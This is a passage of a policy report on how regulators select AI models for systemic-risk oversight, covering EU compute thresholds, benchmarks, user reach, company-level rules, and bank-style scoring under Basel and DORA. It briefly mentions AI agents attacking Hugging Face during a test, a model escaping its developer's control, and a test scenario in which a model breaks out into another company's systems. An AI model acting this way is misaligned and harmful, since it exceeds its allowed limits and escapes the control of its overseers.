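6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or nearly four times the EU threshold. A more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues cite gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the simple one is only about 6% too low.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the training run. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, they would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which fits the usual two to four months for a run of this kind.

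For 23 models with enough public information, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference hardly matters for Llama, but another model could fall below the 10²⁵ threshold by one method (0.9 × 10²⁵) and above it by the other (1.26 × 10²⁵). Erben and colleagues would require both figures and take their geometric mean, which here is about 1.06 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

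Deciding which computation to count is harder. Recital 111 includes all computation intended to improve a model before deployment, such as that used to generate artificial training data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used to generate artificial data that another developer could reuse, because such data resembles any other dataset, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests counting it.

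The choice of which computation to count can change the total greatly. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the search for moves because it depended on what the program had already learned. Similar questions arise for language models that generate many attempts at a problem and learn from the successful ones.

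The Commission also depends on providers for most of these figures. It could compare the two estimates and investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. Cloud companies could check some of the figures against their own records, but it is unclear whether the Act gives the Commission access to those records.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the case for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper on their features and limitations. They argue that compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not for deciding what safeguards those models need. Regulators can estimate compute before a model exists, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. More compute also costs more, so small firms rarely cross the threshold. Heim also co-wrote the JRC study, which makes much the same case, so the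 two are not independent endorsements.

There is good evidence that compute predicts general ability. Erben and colleagues present a comparison of 231 language models in which those with more training compute were better at predicting the next token. But they report that compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. An assessor worried about biological weapons cares about a few particular tasks, and may not learn much about a model's performance on them from its average ability.

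Sara Hooker concludes in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail. Her main objection is that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so policymakers who rely on a fixed number overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model of a given size can do.

DeepSeek's models support her view. The Chinese company released DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. (Using all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵.) The company then built R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took roughly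 20% of R1's compute, which would bring the total to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1 was much better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 405B, which had used about nine times as much compute.

Improvements made after the main training run can take even less compute. In one study that Erben and colleagues describe, the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Earlier models had needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. The small models seem less flexible than large ones outside such tests, so this is weaker evidence than R1.

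Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, is another way to gain ability with little compute. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by including the original model's compute in the test for whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Erben and the other JRC experts would count only the computation the larger model spends on teaching. If a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train is distilled into one that takes 10²⁴, the small model's total is far above 10²⁵ if the guidelines' approach also applies to that threshold, and probably far below it on the JRC experts' approach. Including the original model's compute is better suited to catching dangerous copies, but this rule is hard to enforce when a developer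 has secretly collected a competitor's answers.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's o1 was an early example of a model that does better when it reasons for longer. A customer who pays for an hour of reasoning instead of a minute may get a much more capable system, but its training compute is the same.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training. Both models were probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's presumption would apply to each. But a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could well fall between them, and would then select the older model and miss its more capable successor. Epoch did not expect the decline in training compute to last.

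Hooker is right that falling below a compute threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe. Heim and Koessler's narrower claim still holds, because a regulator who has to choose before any tests exist has no better measure than compute. But it would be a mistake to leave a model like R1 unexamined because it was cheap to train.

### How many models pass the threshold

A filter is useful only if it leaves assessors with a manageable number of models. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, so its workload could range from less than one model per person to about 56.

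They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, partly because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They aim to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Code of Practice's safety chapter was written on a similar assumption, that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Raising the compute threshold would solve the problem only briefly. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the same share of new models would pass a tenfold higher threshold after about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also discuss tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. A threshold set this way would adjust automatically, but developers could not know in advance whether their next model would qualify, and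 a leading company could raise the threshold for everyone by announcing a very large run.

Better training methods, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. If a dangerous ability that once took 10²⁶ operations now takes 10²⁵, a threshold low enough to catch it may also cover hundreds of harmless models. Erben and colleagues prefer to keep the selection small and deal with models trained with less compute in other ways. That makes sense given the number of assessors, but it relies heavily on the Commission's power to designate models, which the Commission does not yet seem to have used.

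### Testing capabilities directly

Article 51 also allows the Commission to identify high-impact capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. This avoids having to infer ability from compute, which is uncertain. The JRC published a separate expert study of this approach, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*. Anyone using the approach has to combine scores from different tests and decide how close a model must come to the best model to count as having high-impact capabilities.

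Combining scores can hide the ability that matters. If one model scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in biology, and another scores 60 and 70, both average 65. An assessor worried about pathogens should examine the second model first, but couldn't tell that from the averages.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. GSM8K once separated strong models from weak ones, but leading models now solve nearly all of its problems, and a test on which every model scores 97% or more cannot show which is the most advanced. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with those on the old one, so a legal threshold of, say, 80% no longer represents the same level of capability.

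A low score also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. The small model that scored 45% on GSM8K reached 68% after someone spent a little on further training, so it had the potential for the higher score all along. Developers usually want high scores to attract customers, but a threshold that brings extra duties gives them a reason to score just below it. Assessors who rely on a company's own results need to know how hard its testers tried to get a high score.

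Capability is also hard to assess early. According to Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after its release or once deployers start using it. Compute is a rougher measure, but regulators can know it months earlier.

The larger difficulty is the moving target that Hacker and colleagues object to. Erben and colleagues treat it as a practical question about the purpose of selection. If the purpose is to learn what is coming, assessors should examine the first models to reach a new level and can skip later ones that only catch up. If the purpose is to control every model with a dangerous ability, assessors need a fixed level, and the number of models above it will grow every year.

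A relative test works well for the first purpose but poorly for the second, because a model keeps its dangerous abilities when a competitor overtakes it. Those abilities may matter less if society prepares in the meantime, as Erben and colleagues note, but that preparation does not depend on how models rank. A regulator could use the relative test to choose what to examine first, then apply what it learns about a dangerous ability to every model that has it.

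### Whether being among the most advanced is enough

Lawyers can disagree about whether being one of the most advanced models is enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. Article 51 of the EU AI Act supports the view that it is, because it states that a model "shall be classified" that way if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines only by comparison with the most advanced models. Recital 111 explains that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

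Article 52, however, lets a provider concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. This exception would be pointless if being among the most advanced models were enough to establish systemic risk.

Part of the confusion comes from two different arguments that a provider might make. A company that uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a failed experiment and ends up with a mediocre model can argue that compute is misleading in its case and that the model has no high-impact capabilities. A company whose model matches the best on general tests has to rely on the exception if it claims that the model cannot do anything dangerous.

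According to Orrick, the guidelines place the burden on the provider to rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities, which is what the first company is trying to do. The second company has a harder task because it must prove a negative about a model with many uses. Advanced capability is therefore best treated as enough by default but not conclusive. The guidelines do not settle this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

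There are practical reasons to keep the exception narrow. Erben and colleagues admit that the relationship between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood, so a company will usually have little evidence that its model is harmless. If every provider could delay its duties by arguing that its model is harmless, the AI Office would spend its time on disputes over classification. But without an exception, a rule based only on rank would keep selecting the best models even if they stopped being dangerous.

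### Counting a model's users

Reach, the number of people or businesses that use a model directly, predicts how widely an ordinary fault could spread. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the JRC, that reach deserves attention separately from capability. A chatbot with a slight political bias does little to any one user, but it might shift public opinion across millions of conversations, even if the model is not advanced. Röttger and colleagues consider such risks less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost certainly already present.

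Their measure is the number of users who send more than *N* requests to a model within a period *T*. If *N* is ten and *T* is a month, someone who asks a chatbot a question every day counts, but someone who tries it twice does not. They suggest monthly reports and do not give a value for *N*, saying only that it should be above one and low enough to include casual users.

Companies that offer a model through a website or app can count registered users, or internet addresses if people don't register. Counting is harder when software firms connect to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A firm with a million customers may appear to the model's provider as a single user. Röttger and colleagues propose that such firms report how many customers they have and that the AI Office add up the figures for each model. They expect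 that counting some people twice would have a negligible effect.

The JRC experts reject two sources of information that would be easier to obtain. Downloads and online mentions measure popularity rather than use, and surveys fail because few people know which version of a model they are using. The experts expect that a reporting threshold in the thousands of users would cover hundreds of companies, and that reach would become relevant to a model's classification only when it had millions of users. They do not address whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

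A product may also spread its users over several models. If a chatbot with six million users sends a quarter of them to each of four versions, each version has 1.5 million. The provider could then stay below a threshold of two million, even if all four versions have the same fault. Adding up users across closely related versions would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which versions are closely related.

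The proposal's most important limit is that it does not count people who are affected by a model but do not use it. Suppose 200,000 recruiters use hiring tools built on one model to screen a billion applications. Only the recruiters would count towards the model's reach, so it would fall below a threshold of one million users.

Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure because otherwise nearly everyone on the internet would be within reach of every major model. That is a good reason to ignore people who only see an AI-generated advertisement, but a weak one for ignoring job applicants, whom employers can count. A regulator could ask deployers how many people their systems make decisions about and record that figure separately from the number of users.

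The study also leaves out models in critical settings such as healthcare, infrastructure and finance. A model that a few hundred nurses use to sort emergency patients has very small reach but could do great harm. Reach also fails to identify powerful models with few users. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The restriction probably reduced the risk of misuse, but an assessor who selected models by number of users would have missed one that its own developer considered too dangerous for general release.

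EU law already contains two measures of reach. One is in Annex XIII of the AI Act, under which the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This threshold measures how many businesses have access to the model, not how much they depend on it, so 10,000 cafés that use it to write menus would meet the threshold, but five banks that use it to approve payments would not. Meeting the threshold does not automatically classify a model as posing systemic risk, because it satisfies only one of several criteria that the Commission has to weigh.

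The other measure is the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. It counts all users of a service, whichever models the service runs on, so users don't have to be divided between model versions. But it would miss a model built into a thousand smaller products with 100,000 users each, even though those products might have 100 million users in total.

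It is doubtful whether reach alone can put a model in the AI Act's systemic-risk class. Recital 111 suggests that it can, because it refers to high-impact capabilities "or" a significant impact due to reach, as does Article 51, which refers to capabilities "or an impact". But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues consider a reach criterion legally feasible as one factor among others, which is safer than treating reach as sufficient, at least until a court rules.

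### Selecting companies instead of models

All these measures require assessors to tell one model from another. Erben and colleagues warn that this is becoming harder as developers update models continuously, merge them and train them on each other's output. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law select companies instead, for example by their spending on AI research and development.

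A rule that applies to the company has clear advantages for risks that arise before release, because it can cover the company's security, internal use of AI and experiments before a model is finished. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so their popularity with customers would not have indicated the danger. A company-level rule also reduces the incentive to keep each model just below a threshold.

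Company size is a crude measure of danger. A start-up with wealthy investors and no sales might train a frontier model, while a large retailer with a simple chatbot poses little risk. Spending on AI research predicts capability better than revenue does, but companies have some freedom to decide what counts as research. A revenue test is easier to check because companies already keep audited accounts, and it exempts firms that could not afford to comply.

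California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI, selects developers by both compute and company size. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller developer therefore has lighter duties even if its model is just as capable.

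The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 selected companies by their spending on computing power, with a threshold of $100 million. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's and replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test. Spending was arguably the better guide to risk, because a company can spend $100 million on training before it has sold anything.

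These laws select companies by compute and size, then define the harm the companies must look for. In California, the harm must come from a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

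The single-incident condition leaves out much of what makes a risk systemic. If an AI agent defrauded two million people of $1,000 each, the loss would be $2 billion, but the law would cover it only if regulators treated the whole fraud as one incident. If a faulty triage model caused one extra death in each of 100 hospitals over a year, the deaths would share a cause but happen separately. The model's behaviour would also fall outside the listed kinds, because it would only have given bad advice.

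The biased hiring model fits the definition even less well, since it might treat ten million people unfairly without killing or injuring anyone or damaging property.

A legislature can have good reasons for such a definition, because companies then know what to look for and courts can decide whether an event qualifies. Laws on employment, medical devices and fraud may deal with some of what it leaves out. But those laws mostly apply to one employer, device or offender at a time, so they may miss a fault in a shared model.

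### Which systems each measure misses

How a law combines its criteria matters as much as which ones it uses. California's heaviest duties apply only when both compute and revenue are high, which keeps the list short but leaves out any system that falls short on either. The EU's criteria are alternatives, so a model below the compute threshold can still qualify through its impact. This covers more systems, but only if someone has the time and information to find them.

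The table shows which of seven kinds of system each measure would select if used alone. The reach column counts only direct users, with a threshold of one million.

| System | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Capability close to the best models | Reach | Company revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model that a large company offers only to selected partners | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
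| Frontier model from a start-up with few sales | Yes | Yes | Only if popular | No |
| Cheaply trained model with strong reasoning, from a small company | No | Yes | Only if popular | No |
| Large company's unfinished model, still in training | Yes, once the total passes the line | Only if someone tests it | No | Yes |
| Large company's older chatbot with millions of users | Only if its training passed the line | No | Yes | Yes |
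| Modest model behind hiring tools that screen a billion applications for 200,000 recruiters | No | No | No | Only if the provider is large |
| Small specialised model that helps run a power grid | No | No | No | Only if the provider is large |

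## How bank regulators rank institutions by the damage their failure would do

After the crisis of 2007–2008, bank regulators found that no single measure could identify the institutions whose failure would do the most damage, so they averaged several. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the main economies, named the first global systemically important banks in November 2011 (FSB, *2025 list of global systemically important banks*, 2025). It used a method from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. The same calculation would work for AI providers, but much of the information it requires does not exist for them.

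### The Basel score

The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, score each bank in five equally weighted categories.

| Category | Indicators and their share of the total score | Why it matters when a bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Other banks cannot quickly take over a large bank's business |
| Cross-border activity | Claims (10%) and liabilities (10%) in other countries | Authorities in many countries have to coordinate |
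| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities issued (6.67% each) | Distress spreads through contracts |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients and payments handled (6.67% each); new securities underwritten and trading volume (3.33% each) | Customers lose services that few others offer |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | Winding up the bank takes longer and costs more |

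For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks. They express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 3% of the sample's exposures scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores.

Suppose a bank scores 300 each for size, cross-border activity and interconnectedness, and 200 for complexity. It scores 800 for substitutability because it handles a large share of the world's payments and client assets. The average of the five scores is 380. But the Committee caps substitutability at 500, because it found in 2013 that this category was affecting such banks' scores more than it had intended. The cap lowers the average to 320.

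A bank that scores at least 130 goes on the list. Supervisors can also add a bank with a lower score, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence.

Each indicator is a bank's share of a total, so no bank's score changes if every bank doubles its derivatives. The scores rank banks against one another but don't show whether the whole banking system is becoming more dangerous. The EU AI Act's comparison with "the most advanced models" has a similar weakness.

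### Extra capital for the banks on the list

Banks on the list need more capital to absorb losses. Under the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers*, the extra amount depends on the bank's score and is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. The last column shows the 2026 list, as reproduced in Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

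| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven banks, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen banks, including Deutsche Bank, ING and Wells Fargo |

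In the example above, the cap on substitutability moves the bank from bucket 3 to bucket 2. If the bank has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, its extra capital requirement falls from €10 billion to €7.5 billion. A bank that falls short must agree a plan with its supervisor to restore the capital, and faces limits on dividends until it does. Regulators keep the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from growing further. Banks on the list must also issue debt that authorities can write down or convert into shares in a crisis, and prepare plans for their own failure.

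The 29 banks on the list were the same in 2026 as in 2025, and only two changed bucket. Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reports that BNP Paribas's capital buffer rose from 1.5% to 2%, while that of the Japanese bank MUFG fell from 1.5% to 1%. According to Portfolio, the FSB said scores changed mostly because the banks' activities changed, and complexity had the strongest effect.

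JPMorgan Chase ranks highest because its failure would do the most damage. The Basel Committee states that the score measures the impact of a bank's failure, not its likelihood, so a high score does not mean that a bank is fragile. Regulators use the score to decide how much extra capital each bank should hold to make its failure less likely. If one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, regulators can equalise the expected damage by making the first bank's failure a fifth as likely as the second's. They use other tools to judge how close a bank is to trouble.

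### Whether the rules made banking safer

Credit Suisse was on the list when it needed an emergency takeover by UBS in early 2023, according to DAS INVESTMENT's *Rat für Finanzstabilität*. This shows that a bank can be on the list, meet extra requirements for years and still need rescuing. But we can't tell from one failure whether the rules make failures rarer, because we don't know how many large banks would have failed without them.

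The rules also aim to limit the damage when a large bank fails, but this work is unfinished. A recent FSB review found that few of its members had public funding arrangements in place that could credibly support a large bank while authorities wound it up or restructured it.

The Basel Committee wants banks to respond to their scores, so it publishes the totals and cut-offs that let a bank work out how a decision would change its capital requirement. A bank can lower its score by giving up some of its complex or international business, which makes its failure less damaging. It could also shrink certain positions just before the end of the year and rebuild them in January, which would lower its score because supervisors use year-end figures. BNP Paribas's latest classification, for example, used data from 31 December 2025, according to Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de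 l'ACPR* (2026).

The annual list can't show whether a bank that moves down has become less dangerous or has only lowered its year-end figures to improve its score. Supervisors would need to compare those figures with the bank's figures from the rest of the year to tell the difference. An AI provider whose users were counted only in December would have the same incentive to lower its count, and could do so by delaying a large customer's launch until January.

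### Measuring systemic risk from share prices

Some economists prefer to estimate a bank's importance from financial markets. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, start from Value at Risk, the loss that a bank has, say, a 99% chance of not exceeding. They then ask how much worse the outlook for the whole financial system becomes when that bank is in trouble. Their measure, ΔCoVaR, is the system's Value at Risk when the bank is in distress minus the system's Value at Risk when the bank is having a median week. If *X* is the bank's loss, then at the 99% level

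ΔCoVaR = VaR₉₉(system | *X* = VaR₉₉(bank)) − VaR₉₉(system | *X* = VaR₅₀(bank)).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the system's 99% Value at Risk is 4% of its market value when the bank has a median week, and 9% when the bank's loss is at its own 99% Value at Risk. ΔCoVaR is then five percentage points. To compare banks of different sizes, Adrian and Brunnermeier multiply ΔCoVaR by the market value of the bank's shares. If this bank's shares are worth $100 billion, the result is $5 billion. For a bank with shares worth $10 billion and a ΔCoVaR of seven points, the result is $0.7 billion.

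This measure also leaves out the likelihood of failure. It defines each bank's distress by that bank's own worst weeks, so a cautious bank and a reckless one count as distressed equally often. ΔCoVaR cannot separate contagion from correlated failure either, because it would be high both for a bank that drags others down and for one that merely holds the same bad loans as everyone else.

The estimates need a lot of data. Adrian and Brunnermeier used weekly share returns from 1971 to 2013 for all publicly traded US banks, broker-dealers, insurers and real estate companies. For a firm listed throughout, that is about 2,200 weeks, of which only 22 fall in the worst 1%. They warn in a 2011 post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that risk seems tamed after a run of good years and that the estimate can then jump when something goes wrong. A regulator who relied on the estimate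 would be lax in a boom and strict in a crisis. So they also built a version that forecasts ΔCoVaR from features such as a bank's size and how much it borrows. Using data up to the end of 2006, it would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR seen in the crisis, which would have been a useful but partial warning.

AI has nothing like this record. Only about 210 weeks passed between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and early December 2026, so the worst 1% is just two weeks. Share prices are also a poor measure of the harm AI does, a larger problem that more time would not fix. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, but an AI provider's shares may not move at all when its model wrongly rejects job applicants, because the applicants are not its customers and may never learn what happened. There is also no weekly index of harm to hospitals, employers or courts that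 could stand in for "the system".

Outages are the exception, because they are easy to date. A researcher could record when each provider's service goes down and check whether hospitals that use it have longer delays on those days. But this would not measure the harm from models that stay online and give wrong answers.

### Technology suppliers that finance depends on

Regulators have recently extended this kind of oversight to companies that are not banks, which is a closer parallel to AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for financial firms since January 2025, lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* lists the main criteria: how much the financial system relies on the supplier, how concentrated that reliance is, how easily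 firms could replace the supplier, and how much harm a disruption could cause. The first 19 designations, in November 2025, included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as the data company Bloomberg and the telecoms operator Orange.

The authorities can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them, issue recommendations and, in some cases, impose penalties, as Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) explains. If a supplier persistently fails to fix serious problems, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using its service. This threat is weakest against the most important suppliers, because a regulator will hesitate to cut banks off from a service they cannot replace.

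The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", in which the Treasury designates suppliers and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The Treasury designated the first four, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, in July 2026 (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, 2026). It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, 2026). Five of the nine companies are also on the EU's list, and British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing such suppliers. UK oversight covers only the services that are systemic for finance, so a regulator could examine the cloud service a company sells to banks but not the hiring tool it sells to supermarkets.

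Neither list includes a company that mainly develops AI models. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) reports that a committee of MPs had recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. In the EU, the official who directs DORA oversight said in December that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no date. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* also quotes Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank, who expects an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later".

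According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has monitored the risk from dependence on outside suppliers since 2017, and from cloud providers since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a small number of cloud and other critical providers could increase the risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly. When the Treasury announced the first UK designations of critical third parties, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that such suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk" as financial firms come to depend on them (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026). Her reasoning applies equally to an AI model that many banks share, although she was not speaking about AI in particular.

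The FSB consulted in 2026 on sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. In July, the EU's supervisory authorities similarly set out how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier AI. Their statement placed no new legal duties on AI providers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026).

Guidance for individual firms helps with only part of the problem. A bank can negotiate a better contract and prepare for an outage, but it can't see how many of its competitors rely on the same model. It may not even know that it uses the model, if a software supplier has built the model into another product. Only a regulator that collects information from many firms can find out that they depend on the same model.

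### Scoring a hypothetical AI provider

The Basel method could be adapted to AI by replacing its five categories with rough equivalents. The figures below are invented.

| Basel category | AI equivalent | Provider's share of the market total |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Users | 40% |
| Interconnectedness | Integrations into other companies' products | 30% |
| Substitutability | Uses that customers could not quickly move elsewhere | 50% |
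| Complexity | Actions that AI agents take without human approval | 20% |
| Cross-border activity | Use outside the provider's home country | 40% |

The score is (40 + 30 + 50 + 20 + 40) / 5 = 36%, or 3,600 basis points.

That is almost seven times the lower limit of the top bucket for banks, but the comparison means very little because scores depend on the number of institutions in the sample. In a sample of 75 equal-sized banks, each would score about 133, so the cut-off of 130 is close to the average. Ten equal AI providers would score 1,000 each, and all would be selected. The cap on substitutability does not transfer well either. It would lower this provider's score to 2,700 by ignoring most of its hard-to-replace uses, where an outage would do the most damage.

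Like the bank score, this one ranks providers by the damage their failure would do. Suppose a second provider scores 1,200 to the first's 3,600, and that damage is proportional to the score. If the first has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure this year and the second a 1% chance, the expected damage is 3.6 for the first and 12 for the second. An assessor who went by the score alone would start with the first provider, even though the second has more than three times the expected damage.

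"Failure" is also less clearly defined for an AI provider than for a bank. A bank fails when it cannot pay what it owes. An AI provider might suffer an outage, go out of business, or keep running while its model makes biased decisions. Hard-to-replace uses matter a great deal in an outage, but hardly at all when a hiring model ranks applicants unfairly. The important figure is then the number of applicants, which none of the five shares includes. An assessor would therefore need a separate score for each kind of failure, with different weights.

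### What AI providers lack and what carries over

Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish the figures used to calculate their scores, and supervisors and auditors already check their accounts. AI providers have no agreed way to count users, integrations or autonomous actions, so two companies with identical businesses could report very different shares. A regulator could fix this by writing definitions and requiring reports, much as the Basel Committee did for banks.

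A more basic difference is that AI has nothing like capital. BNP Paribas had core capital worth 12.91% of its risk-weighted assets in September 2026, and its shareholders would lose that money before its depositors lost anything. An AI provider can set money aside for compensation, but a patient whom a triage model misjudges is hurt before anyone pays, so a 2% surcharge would not protect her. To reduce the damage, the hospital needs a nurse who checks the model's decisions or a backup that works without it.

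The lack of records on past failures is a smaller gap, because regulators can start collecting them. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026), financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, the first year of reporting under DORA. About 29% began with an outside supplier, and two thirds caused little or no disruption. These records should help regulators estimate how often suppliers fail, though they will contain few subtle errors, because firms rarely report those as incidents.

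Some features of the bank rules would be useful for AI even without this information. Supervisors score the whole banking group, so a bank can't lower its score by dividing its business among subsidiaries. The same rule would stop an AI provider from staying below a threshold by spreading its users over several versions of a model. The buckets also raise requirements in smaller steps. A bank whose score goes from 229 to 230 needs another 0.5% of capital, whereas a model that passes the EU's compute threshold takes on a set of duties all at once.

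The Basel Committee also requires a stronger justification from a bank's home supervisor for lowering the bank's requirement than for raising it. Governments that want their own AI companies to succeed would have the same reason to be lenient with them.

The question about substitutes may be the easiest to borrow from bank regulation, because an assessor can put it to a model's users without the provider's help. A hospital can work out how many hours it could run without a model and how long it would take to switch to another. If a hundred hospitals name the same model and none could switch within a week, a regulator can tell that they depend heavily on it without knowing its training compute or test scores.

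## What closer assessment of a selected system involves

When EU law singles out a model for closer assessment, the company that built it still does most of the assessing. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out the steps. According to a European Commission FAQ, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it.

Suppose one of these providers is training a general-purpose model that will exceed the EU's compute threshold. Early results suggest that the model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. This ability could help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them.

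### Testing what the model can do

The provider first writes a framework that defines its risk tiers, lists the safeguards required for each tier, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. The provider must approve this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before releasing the model.

During training, the provider runs quick tests, which it can automate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, suggests running them whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, and before the model gets new tools. The full assessment takes longer, and the provider has to complete it before release.

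The full assessment always covers cyber offence because it is one of the four risks that every signatory must examine. The provider then writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. In one, a criminal group with little technical skill asks the model to find a weakness in software that many hospitals use, then locks their patient records and demands a ransom. In another, a skilled team uses the model to attack a hundred companies at once. In a third, the model breaks out of a test and into another company's systems without a human attacker.

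The scenarios determine what the provider tests. For the first scenario, testers need to know how much the model helps a beginner, and for the second, how much of an attack it can carry out unaided. Under the Code, the provider chooses the number of scenarios, so a danger nobody thought of may go untested. To reduce this risk, the provider also has to run open-ended tests and gather evidence that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks, interviews with security experts and information about what rival models can do.

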